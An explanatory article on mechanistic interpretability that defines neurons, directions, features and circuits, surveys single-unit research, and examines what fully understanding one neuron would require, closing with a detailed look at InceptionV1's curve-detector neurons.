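# Understanding neural networks one unit at a time

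## What are the units of a neural network, and who proposed to study them one by one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small, similar calculations. Each calculation depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by running the network on examples and making small changes to them until the outputs are right often enough. People therefore know exactly what arithmetic a trained network performs, but very little about why it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain why by looking for the mechanisms inside the network.

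Some researchers hope to understand neural networks by studying their smallest meaningful parts. For each part, they want to know what makes it respond, how the weights produce that response, and how the rest of the network uses it. This aim can be called "atomic-level understanding", though that isn't an established technical term. The choice of parts matters a good deal. In the broadest sense, a unit is any part of a network that produces one number for a given input and that someone studies as a single thing. The neuron is the obvious candidate.

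### Neurons, layers and channels

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, f is the activation function and a is the neuron's activation. A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, the bias sets how large the weighted sum must be for the activation to be above zero.

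Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy example that leaves out the bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. ReLU leaves this total unchanged because it is positive. Nearly all of the activation comes from the third input. A bias of −1 would have lowered the total to −0.334 and the activation to zero. Another neuron with the same inputs has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its total is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

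A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs and compute their sums in parallel. The next layer takes the list of their activations as its input. In the first layer, the inputs are raw data, such as the brightness of pixels. In later layers, they are the activations of other neurons, so each weight there applies to an input whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

Networks for images usually have convolutional layers, where the word "neuron" can mean different things. The weights form a small grid, called a filter, which slides across the image (or the previous layer's output) and computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of activations. Some researchers, Feucht and Bau note, call this map a channel and reserve "neuron" for one position in it, while much of the work on interpreting neurons treats the filter itself as the neuron. The choice affects how many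 neurons a network has. The online journal Distill's figure of around 10,000 unique neurons for the image classifier InceptionV1 is a count of filters, with each filter counted once regardless of how many positions it is applied to. A channel still fits the definition of a unit if "input" means one patch of the image.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's chat assistants, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and successive components add their results to that list. Among these components are the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, where the neurons are. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form of what a block adds for one token:

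W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the token's current list. Each neuron owns one row of the matrix W₁ and one column of W₂. The row determines what the neuron responds to. The column, multiplied by the activation, is what the neuron contributes to the residual stream. Some newer models, Llama 3 among them, have gated blocks that multiply two weighted sums together for each neuron, so the simple formula no longer quite fits, but each neuron still yields one number per token. Transformers also contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another and have no neurons in this sense.

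### Directions, features and circuits

One can combine a layer's activations into a single number by multiplying each by a coefficient and adding the results. The activations in Feucht and Bau's toy layer are 0.67, 1.57 and 0.00, so the coefficients 0.6, 0.8 and 0 give 1.66. Such a weighted combination is called a direction, because one can think of the activations as a point in space and the coefficients as an arrow. A neuron is the simplest sort of direction, since the coefficients 1, 0 and 0 return just the first neuron's activation.

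Researchers favour neurons over other directions because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' own axes a special place in the computation. Barez and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, because if one rotated its coordinates and adjusted the neighbouring weights to match, the network would compute the same thing. So there is some reason to expect a neuron in an MLP block to mean something by itself, but much less reason to expect this of a single coordinate of the residual stream.

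"Feature" is the most troublesome word in the field. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that interpretability researchers use it for: a neuron, a direction, a node in a circuit, and an element of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. (A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few components from a large set. The older literature on dictionary learning calls each vector in such a set an atom, which has no connection with "atomic-level" in the sense above.)

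A worse ambiguity is that "feature" sometimes means a component of the network and sometimes a property of the input, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. "The curve feature" could be a line in a photograph or the neuron that responds to it. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Confusing them mixes up the question of what a network represents with the question of which part of it does the representing.

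It is clearer to reserve "property" for something in the input and to use "feature" for a direction or learned component that someone claims, perhaps wrongly, stands for one such property. Definitions differ in how much they require of a feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the essay that opened a project at OpenAI on reading the weights of image classifiers. It counts any scalar function of the input as a feature and treats "meaningful" as an extra qualification. Barez and colleagues have a stricter definition, in which the activation must both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it.

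A circuit is a set of units and the weighted connections between them that carry out some computation. In the toy layer, the connection from the third input to the first neuron is the weight 1.01. The connection between two directions is the sum of all the weights that link their neurons, each multiplied by the coefficients at both ends. Olah and colleagues meant something fairly small, often with fewer than a dozen features. People now use the term more loosely, and a node in a circuit may be an entire attention head or MLP block.

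### The study of single units before 2020

Long before deep learning, researchers asked whether one part of a network can have a meaning of its own. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) described two extreme answers. On the localist view, which he traced to Barlow (1972), each concept has a single neural unit. On the distributed view, a concept is a pattern of activity across a large part of the cortex.

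The case for distributed patterns was mostly about generalisation. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of the same units are active for gorillas, so the change also affects what the network predicts about gorillas. If chimpanzees and gorillas had one unit each, the network would need an extra mechanism to generalise from one to the other. The same chapter warns that it is easy to think one understands the behaviour of a network with hand-set connections, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. The warning applies fairly easily to trained networks that someone else is trying to interpret.

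Individual units in a distributed representation can still be interpretable. Hinton's demonstration used two family trees of identical shape, written out as facts of the form person, relationship, person. The network received the first two items and had to supply the third. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate who resembled whom, and the network had to form its own internal patterns. Hinton reported that these patterns made explicit the features that were only implicit in the facts. Each person is represented by a pattern over several units, but a single unit may stand for something simple, as in his example of a unit that is active for old people. He also suggested avoiding the question of whether the network really understands "old" by listing the people for whom the unit is active. The unit then divides everyone into two groups, and the division is a good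 one if it helps to express the regularities in the facts.

Recording from single cells had long been routine in neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex is the classic example. At the extreme, a neuron might respond to one concept and nothing else, and such a neuron was nicknamed a "grandmother cell". Feucht and Bau describe the best-known candidate, a cell in the human hippocampus reported in a 2005 paper by Quiroga and colleagues. It fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. Kreiman, one of that paper's authors, has since come to doubt this line of work.

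People still look for such cells in artificial networks. Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) examines TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, for neurons that respond selectively to one diagnostic code in hospital records. Most neurons showed no such selectivity. The best scored 0.73 on a selectivity scale from 0 to 1, and the best matches were statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner consider this short of a grandmother cell.

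Early researchers of deep networks looked for the input that a neuron responds to most. In 2009, Erhan proposed computing this input by starting from an arbitrary image and adjusting it step by step to raise the neuron's activation, while keeping the input's overall magnitude fixed. In a network trained on handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late layers. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found a similar progression, from edges to increasingly complex patterns, in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, also have some interpretable neurons. Karpathy and colleagues, and then Li and colleagues, inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation, although nobody had trained the networks to do so.

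Bau's doctoral work matched neurons to concepts more systematically. He and his collaborators took the parts of an image where a neuron was most active and measured how much they overlapped with the parts that a separate program had labelled "snow", "head" or "plane". They also used ablation, switching a unit off to see how the output changes. Removing one snow unit from a scene classifier reduced its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent.

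Researchers did not agree about this work. Olah and colleagues describe a sceptical literature that grew up alongside it. Some papers suggested that image networks respond mostly to texture and local structure. Others suggested that readable neurons matter less to a network than unreadable ones, or that researchers had misread them. In Bau's scene classifier, however, the more readable units were also the more important. These results came from different networks and different tests, and Olah said in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating such claims.

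### The Circuits project

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 as the first article in Distill's series on circuits. Olah and colleagues started from an analogy with the microscope. They argued that several sciences began when people could suddenly see at a finer scale, which let them study new kinds of things, such as cells, and not only familiar things in more detail. They asked what picture would emerge if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron in a network and its connections. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to consider doing this.

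They modelled their proposal on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, from 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, and the other, that cells form rather as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating strong claims at the same risk, and offered these:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
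2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks (universality).

Their evidence was uneven. For features, they had detailed case studies, especially of neurons that detect curves. For circuits, their examples included a car detector whose weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal: they had found curve detectors and one other simple kind of feature in four well-known image networks, which says little about more complex features. They did not think the project would fail if universality proved false, but it would take far more work, because what was learned about one network might not help with the next.

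Olah's talk turned the programme into a plan with two steps, "not at all easy" in his words. First, correctly understand all the neurons; then understand the weights connecting them. The order follows from what a weight is, a number that links two neurons and tells a reader nothing until he knows what both of them respond to. (First-layer weights are the exception, and the ones people usually look at, because the inputs there are pixels.)

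The plan is about neurons, but the first claim of *Zoom In* is that features are the fundamental units. In 2020 the difference looked small, because Olah and colleagues usually found individual neurons the most helpful directions to talk about. They used other combinations of neurons mainly to deal with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. But the difference matters a lot for the first step. The architecture provides a complete list of a network's neurons, so researchers can work through it and know when they have finished. A layer with more than one neuron has infinitely many directions, and researchers have to discover which of them are features before they can study those features one by one.

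## What would it mean to understand one unit fully?

In one sense, people already understand a neuron completely, because they know its arithmetic exactly. They can also change any number in it and run it again with repeatable results. No biologist has this kind of access to a cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. Natural scientists usually observe something and then look for the mathematics that describes it, whereas interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and need experiments to find out what it means.

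### A formula without a meaning

Take a neuron with two inputs, a and b, and this formula:

ReLU(2a − 3b − 1)

If a is 1 and b is 0, the sum and the activation are both 1. If a and b are both 1, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. The neuron is active only when a is greater than 0.5 + 1.5b. So a excites the neuron, b inhibits it, and b has the larger weight in magnitude. Nobody could tell from this what the neuron represents, whether dogs, tax law or something else.

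Suppose a and b are the activations of two other units in a language model, where a responds to the word "bank" and b responds to talk of money. The neuron then responds to "bank" in passages that aren't about money, which will mostly be about rivers. If a instead responds to smoke in a photograph and b to kitchens, the neuron detects smoke outside kitchens with the same three numbers.

One could replace a and b with their own formulas, and keep substituting until only the raw input is left. This always works, but the result is an enormous expression in pixels or tokens that nobody can read either. A readable account of one neuron therefore has to use terms explained in accounts of other neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally features, rather than neurons or weights. Researchers have to posit these features and then find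 evidence for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

The formula also doesn't specify which inputs occur. If a never rose above 0.5, the neuron would never be active. If b were zero whenever a was positive, the weight of −3 would have no effect.

### Five requirements

No standard definition sets out everything that a full account of a unit should contain. The following list is a synthesis of demands that researchers have mostly made separately. A full account would:

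1. describe what the unit responds to across its whole range of activation, not only at its peak;
2. explain from the incoming weights why it responds to that;
3. describe what later units do with the activation;
4. include any second function, even a rare one;
5. state over which inputs all of this holds.

Much of the field uses a weaker standard. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common practical criterion: a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. The river-bank neuron might pass this test for "river bank", but so might a neuron that responds to fishing, because the two subjects often appear in the same passages. Passing also gives no information about the weights or later units.

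### Responses across the whole range

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat a description of a unit as an approximation, in words, of the function from inputs to activations. Such a description can be too narrow or too broad. Their example is a neuron that is active for pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Dog" is too narrow because it leaves out the cat, and "animal" is too broad because it also fits the three pictures that don't activate the neuron. "Pet" is right because it fits only the pictures that do. Someone who looked only at those pictures couldn't tell whether "pet" or "animal" was the better description.

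The pet neuron is either on or off, whereas real activations vary in strength. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image network that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. Methods that explained only its top activations missed its response to dogs.

Other neurons show the same pattern. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for labelling neurons automatically, reports that the labels fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images quite well, but that images in the top 1 and 5 per cent were often only slightly related to them. Part of the reason is that the image collection had few examples of each complex concept, so once those ran out, other images had to come next in the ranking. Labels for simple properties such as colours fitted these wider sets of images better.

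Mu and Andreas found that 31 per cent of neurons were polysemantic at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined the full range of activations and put the figure at about 85 per cent, counting a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels for all its levels of activation were related. I'd be careful with this number because the weakest activations often had labels so general that they covered nearly every image. Some of the increase may come from weak activity that has no specific meaning.

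A full explanation of a unit has to cover its weak activations if they affect the rest of the network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested this by masking different ranges of activation in the last layer before an image network's classifier. Masking lower ranges changed the predictions about as much as masking the highest one. This seems to support the approach in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), which assigns concepts to ranges of activation rather than to whole neurons. Each range is centered on the neuron's average activation for a concept, and its width is based on the standard deviation. A wider range includes more examples of the concept but also more inputs that don't contain it.

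### Incoming weights and later use

A description of a neuron's responses, however good, doesn't explain why the neuron has them. *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), which Olah wrote for a call for research proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy, suggests three things that "fully reverse engineer" could mean.

One answer is a kind of proof by induction. Researchers start with a theory of what each neuron responds to. For each neuron, they assume the theories about the previous layer are correct and show that the neuron's weights produce the claimed response. For example, if the earlier neurons do detect "bank" and "money", the numbers 2, −3 and −1 produce a river-bank detector.

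Fully understanding a unit could also mean having a theory that explains every weight. For instance, the position of the wheels on cars explains the layout of the weights in InceptionV1's car detector. Ideally, the theory would predict the weights before anyone looked at them, or predict the effects of changing them. Olah warns that these effects often don't follow neatly, even from a full understanding.

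The third is to write the network's weights by hand, without consulting the original, simply from knowing how it works.

For a whole network, the induction also covers what later units do, since one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights. For a single unit, it leaves out how the unit affects later ones. Two language models could each contain a copy of the river-bank neuron that responds to the same inputs for the same reasons, yet the neuron's output might make the word "fishing" more likely in one model and have no effect in the other.

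Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that is merely present in a network from information that later computations use. Language models can encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, so finding such a property in the activations doesn't show that it affects the output.

The usual remedy is an intervention such as ablation, but Hu and colleagues point out that this shows only that a component matters, not what it does. They draw a comparison with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its immediate effect doesn't reliably show what the region itself does. In networks, ablation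 can also understate a component's role, because later components can partly make up for a missing attention head. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to say what operation a component performs, and to predict which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay roughly the same.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent an input. If researchers copy activations from an input that has the property into the network's processing of one that lacks it, the network should become more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property. For the river-bank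 neuron, researchers would force the neuron on during a passage about loans and check whether the model becomes more likely to predict words about fishing.

### Rare functions and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a neuron fires for some property A on 1 input in 10, and for an unrelated property C on 1 input in 100,000. In a million inputs, it fires about 100,000 times for A and 10 times for C. The description "A" is right for about 99.99 per cent of firings, but it is incomplete, and someone who relied on it would not expect the neuron to fire for C.

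C is also hard to find. A researcher who checks 100 random firings has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Looking at the strongest activations might help or make things worse. If the neuron responds most strongly to C, the top ten examples will all be C, and the researcher will describe the neuron by something that accounts for 0.01 per cent of its firings. If it responds only weakly to C, the top examples will all be A.

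Whether the omission matters depends on what C is and what the network does with it. Olah's text for Open Philanthropy gives the example of checking a model for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor will probably recognise the problem. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is much less clear what to conclude. An auditor who had recorded only "wheel" and "car" for these neurons wouldn't know there was a possible bias to investigate.

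The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on the collection of inputs. In a collection of specialist documents, C might appear on every page. What the toy neuron seems to do also depends on the inputs. In geology papers that never mention money, b stays at zero and the neuron looks like a simple detector of the word "bank". In financial news, the neuron would hardly ever be active, and a researcher might conclude that it does nothing.

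Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about interventions. Changing a chat model's activations so that it refuses requests shows that the change works under the conditions tested, but not that it will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. An account of a unit should likewise be limited to the conditions under which it was tested.

### Prediction without explanation

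A table listing a neuron's activation for every possible input would predict its behavior perfectly. For a neuron that looks at a 28-by-28 grid of black or white pixels, the table would have 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, or about 10²³⁶. Even someone who could search it instantly would learn only how the neuron responds to each input, not why it responds that way.

An account of a unit must be shorter than what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this idea from Wilkenfeld, who links understanding to compression. We understand a set of observations when we have something more concise from which we can reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions over time.

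A short account helps only if it uses terms its reader already understands, so what counts as a good account depends partly on the reader. A zip file is shorter than the original, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. The neuron's own formula is an even better example. If the neuron takes its input directly from the grid, the formula has 784 weights and a bias, which is far shorter than 10²³⁶ rows, but we are back at the puzzle of knowing the arithmetic and not what it means.

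The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed a more practical test in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reply to Olah's text. Christiano, who described himself as no expert in the area, thought the right standard was to understand a piece of a network well enough to replace it without making the network perform worse. He had in mind an experiment in which hand-written curve detectors recovered half of the accuracy the network lost when researchers switched off the originals. He thought "fully understand a neural network" was a good goal to aspire to, but that the main obstacle was understanding small pieces deeply.

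Christiano didn't find half very convincing, because setting a neuron to zero may do unusual damage, and a substitute that got only some crude statistics right might repair much of it. He wanted the replacement to work at least as well as the original. He would have accepted any efficient function of the earlier neurons, rather than requiring hand-set weights in the original architecture.

I think this is a strong test of whether an account is accurate, but a weak test of whether anyone understands it. The lookup table would get a perfect score. Requiring an efficient function rules out the table, but not a second neural network trained to imitate the first. Christiano acknowledged something close to this. Researchers who keep correcting their version against the original have to judge whether they still understand their own algorithm. The test can also miss the neuron's response to C, because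 a substitute that handles only A would hardly change average performance.

Christiano didn't expect individual neurons to have simple explanations in general. Many might be "complicated messes" involving unfamiliar concepts, and a person could grasp only one small aspect of them at a time. Often a neuron would make sense only alongside many others. He compared such neurons to a transistor in a computer, which takes part in so many computations that the word "polysemantic" hardly applies. Even then, he thought, people could try to understand the network without a neat label for each neuron, by writing algorithms that they fully understood and that performed as well as the network.

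### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" account concerns the neural network itself. A chat assistant is a larger system that may also include a rule for choosing each word, a hidden prompt and tools such as web search. An account of a neuron can help explain why the network gives one word a high probability, but it may not explain what the assistant as a whole does.

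"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. A rule of thumb that predicts the output well but corresponds to nothing inside the network is a useful fiction, not an ontic explanation.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a process step by step from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with correlations, general laws and explanations by purpose, such as "This neuron is there to find cars." A causal-mechanistic explanation would describe how wheels and windows activate the neuron, and what its activation then does.

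An explanation is falsifiable, in the usual sense from the philosophy of science, if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, "This neuron responds to river banks when money isn't mentioned" is falsifiable, but "This neuron helps with meaning" probably isn't.

The lookup table fails this definition because it contains no steps. But the definition specifies only what kind of explanation to look for, not how complete it must be. A correct account of how our neuron responds to A could meet all four conditions and still leave out C.

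### Yes or no, or a matter of degree?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat accuracy as a matter of degree. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives match the network's own, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs. This is stricter than matching the final output, which two quite different algorithms could do. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision," and add that someone has to choose how to measure precision. An account at the greatest possible precision would include a lot of noise, and how much precision is worth having depends on the purpose. Roughly steering a model requires less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe.

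This seems right to me, but it creates a problem for Olah's proof by induction, in which each layer's theories rest on those for the layer before. Suppose that the theories for each of ten layers hold for 99 per cent of inputs, that the errors are independent, and that one error anywhere spoils the result. The whole chain then holds for only about 90 per cent of inputs. Real errors might cancel out or fall on the same inputs, so the true figure could differ. A nonlinear function can also turn a small error into a large one. For example, if b is zero and a theory predicts that a is 0.7 when it is really 0.5, the toy neuron's predicted activation is 0.4, but its actual activation is zero.

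A single score for how well people understand a network can hide these differences. Olah estimated that about 30 per cent of InceptionV1's neurons had been reverse engineered. This count treats each neuron as either understood or not, but someone might know a neuron's strongest responses precisely without knowing how the next layer uses them.

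## How closely has a single neuron been studied?

Olah and colleagues have probably come closest to fully understanding a neuron. They spent months studying ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, though they had expected the work to take a week. The ten neurons are in a layer called mixed3b. Many of the experiments concern just one of them, number 379 (3b:379 for short), because some of the tests involved a lot of manual work.

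Curves made a good test case. Most researchers accept that the first layers of an image network detect edges, while many doubt claims about detectors for ears or cars, and curve detectors fall in between. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can make as many test images as they like. And mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that they can follow every connection back to the input. It's odd that InceptionV1 has curve detectors at all, since it was trained only to name the objects in photographs.

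### Four claims about one neuron

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things. The researchers separated four claims:

1. **Causality:** curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them.
2. **Generality:** it responds to many sorts of curve, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
3. **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function.
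4. **Family:** the ten neurons detect the same thing at different orientations, and together they cover every orientation.

Purity is the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about every image that doesn't contain a curve.

Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence. Four concern the neuron's responses to computed images, photographs, drawn curves and rotated photographs. The other three use the weights to examine how earlier neurons produce the response, how later neurons use it, and whether a person can rebuild the detector by hand. None of these methods is specific to curves, and several come from visual neuroscience.

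### Computed images and photographs

Feature visualisation is Erhan's method of computing an image that excites a neuron as much as possible. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers added a term that favoured images different from one another. This is good evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, since everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. It is also evidence that no other kind of image excites these neurons about as much as curves do. But the method shows only what excites a neuron most, so it would miss a weaker response like the snow neuron's response to dogs.

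The researchers used photographs to study the rest of the neuron's range. 3b:379 fires (its activation is above zero) on about 11 per cent of image patches. The researchers looked at the weighted sum before ReLU sets negative values to zero, because this also shows how close the neuron is to firing when it doesn't fire. The average sum is about −200. Above zero, the values roughly follow an exponential distribution, so strong firing is very rare.

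The researchers then sampled patches from every part of this range. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the neuron's preferred orientation. Weak activations came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

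Photographs can mislead about what a neuron detects, though. Many of the patches that excite 3b:379 most show clocks, so someone who looked only at these might call it a clock detector. To find out which part of a patch was responsible, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives each earlier neuron's contribution to 3b:379's weighted sum. They turned these contributions into a picture with the same method they used for feature visualisation, and it showed the curves in the image.

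Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, also labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each band of activation, and the labels separated fairly cleanly by activation. Some patches he had labelled unrelated did make the neuron fire, but when the researchers visualized what had contributed to the firing, many of these turned out to contain faint curves. Cammarata had trouble judging such cases because, after looking at hundreds of curves, he had started to see afterimages. The group suggested that the neuron was better than a person at detecting faint curves.

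That may be right, but the check isn't independent of the network. The pictures show what the earlier neurons responded to, and many of those neurons themselves detect lines and small curves. If one of them fired by mistake, the picture would still show a curve.

The sampling method is only a partial test of the neuron's purity. The researchers deliberately included many more strong activations than a random sample would contain, so they had a good chance of finding a rare second function that made the neuron fire strongly. They could easily have missed one that made it fire only weakly.

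### What the 55 per cent means

Most of the time, neuron 3b:379 doesn't fire, and when it does, it usually fires weakly. Nearly all of its strong activations are responses to curves, but they are too rare to see on an ordinary plot of how often each activation level occurs. One could reasonably ask why the neuron should be named for its rarest behaviour.

The researchers answered with a different measure, contribution to expected value. They multiplied each activation level a by p(a), the frequency of that level, which gives more weight to strong firing. For instance, if the positive activations followed an exponential distribution, only about 14 per cent of firings would be stronger than twice the average, but they would supply about 41 per cent of the total activation. When the researchers split the total among Cammarata's labels, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent.

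The 55 per cent figure is the share of the neuron's total activation that comes from patches in which one person saw a curve at roughly the right orientation. It is not the neuron's accuracy, or the share of its firings that are for curves. The other 45 per cent comes from patches labelled as something else, which the researchers attributed to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The faint curves found in "unrelated" patches support this explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the 45 per cent such curves account for. Some of it could be a weak response to something other than curves.

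The measure also assumes that an activation matters in proportion to its size. The researchers considered this assumption conservative because parts of the network keep only the highest activation in a neighbourhood and discard the rest, which would make strong firing matter even more than the 55 per cent figure implies.

The labels couldn't reliably show how many curves 3b:379 misses. When the researchers scaled them up to the whole image collection, most of the patches labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, but small labelling errors have a huge effect on this result. In 100,000 patches, about 89,000 don't make the neuron fire. If Cammarata wrongly labelled 1 in 100 of those as curves, that would add 890 false curves, which could easily outnumber the patches that excite the neuron strongly. The researchers therefore didn't publish an estimate of how many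 curves the neuron misses. Its responses to photographs are much better evidence that it fires strongly only for curves than that it fires strongly for every curve.

### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Drawn curves help with this gap, because the person who draws them knows their exact orientation and radius. The researchers varied both and recorded each neuron's response. Simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neurons' average on photographs, though this is less extreme than it would be if natural activations followed a bell curve. The drawings that excited the neurons most had about the same orientation and curvature as the images from feature visualisation. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the view that the neurons detect curves generally.

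Tight curves excited a neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did. This is expected, because a tight curve turns through more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them.

Since the curve neurons tolerate so many radii, they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. They do respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, and a straight edge is a curve with infinite radius. The researchers tested this possibility by drawing angles. The neurons responded when either side of an angle lined up with part of their preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle matched that curve as closely as an angle can. The responses grew as the researchers rounded off the corner in stages. The response to angles therefore seems to be a by-product of detecting curves rather than a separate function. However, the researchers couldn't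 draw every possible shape, and drawings reveal little about how often these responses occur in photographs.

In the drawings, changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The neuron fires less on average as a curve rotates away from its preferred orientation, but that rule can be quite wrong for a particular pair of images.

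To test joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As the photographs turned, that neuron's response gradually faded and a neighbouring neuron's response rose. This is the main evidence for the claim that the neurons form a family. According to Olah and colleagues, the detectors together cover the full 360 degrees, but the detailed plots for mixed3b had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers said that double curve detectors, other neurons in the layer that respond to curves at two orientations, partly fill these gaps.

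Orientation plots can also mislead when used alone. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers decided it was better described as a detector of tilted circles, but acknowledged that this was a judgement call.

### How the weights detect a curve

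All the tests so far cover only the neuron's inputs and outputs. The weights show why it responds as it does.

The curve neurons in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and from smaller, cruder curve detectors in the layer before. Each earlier neuron connects to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one per position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights in this grid form a curve. This means that at each point along the later neuron's preferred curve, a small curve running in the same direction, which they call a "tangent curve", excites it. When the earlier neuron prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

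A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the preferred curve passes through five positions. At each one, a small curve of the right orientation adds 1 and an opposing one subtracts 1, and the bias is −3. The sums are then:

- a good curve that matches at all five positions: 5 − 3 = 2
- a flatter curve that matches at only four: 4 − 3 = 1
- an image with no curves: 0 − 3 = −3
- an opposing curve: −5 − 3 = −8

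After ReLU, the neuron fires only for the good curve and the flatter one. The sums come in the same order as those for real photographs, where opposing curves also gave the most negative values. This agreement is better evidence than either finding alone, because the weights and the photographs could have given different orders.

Within a grid, if the earlier neuron's orientation is slightly off, the weights are often larger at the end of the curve that it matches better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one member of the family to the next, so someone who understands one of the ten has most of what they need to understand the rest.

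The weights provide evidence about purity that photographs can't. If 3b:379 had an important second function, some set of large weights should produce it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, but they reported many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. Small weights can add up, so the neuron could still have a rare or weak second function. Their grids are also slightly simplified. For many of these neurons, the network applies two sets of weights with a ReLU in between, and the researchers multiplied the sets together as if the ReLU weren't there.

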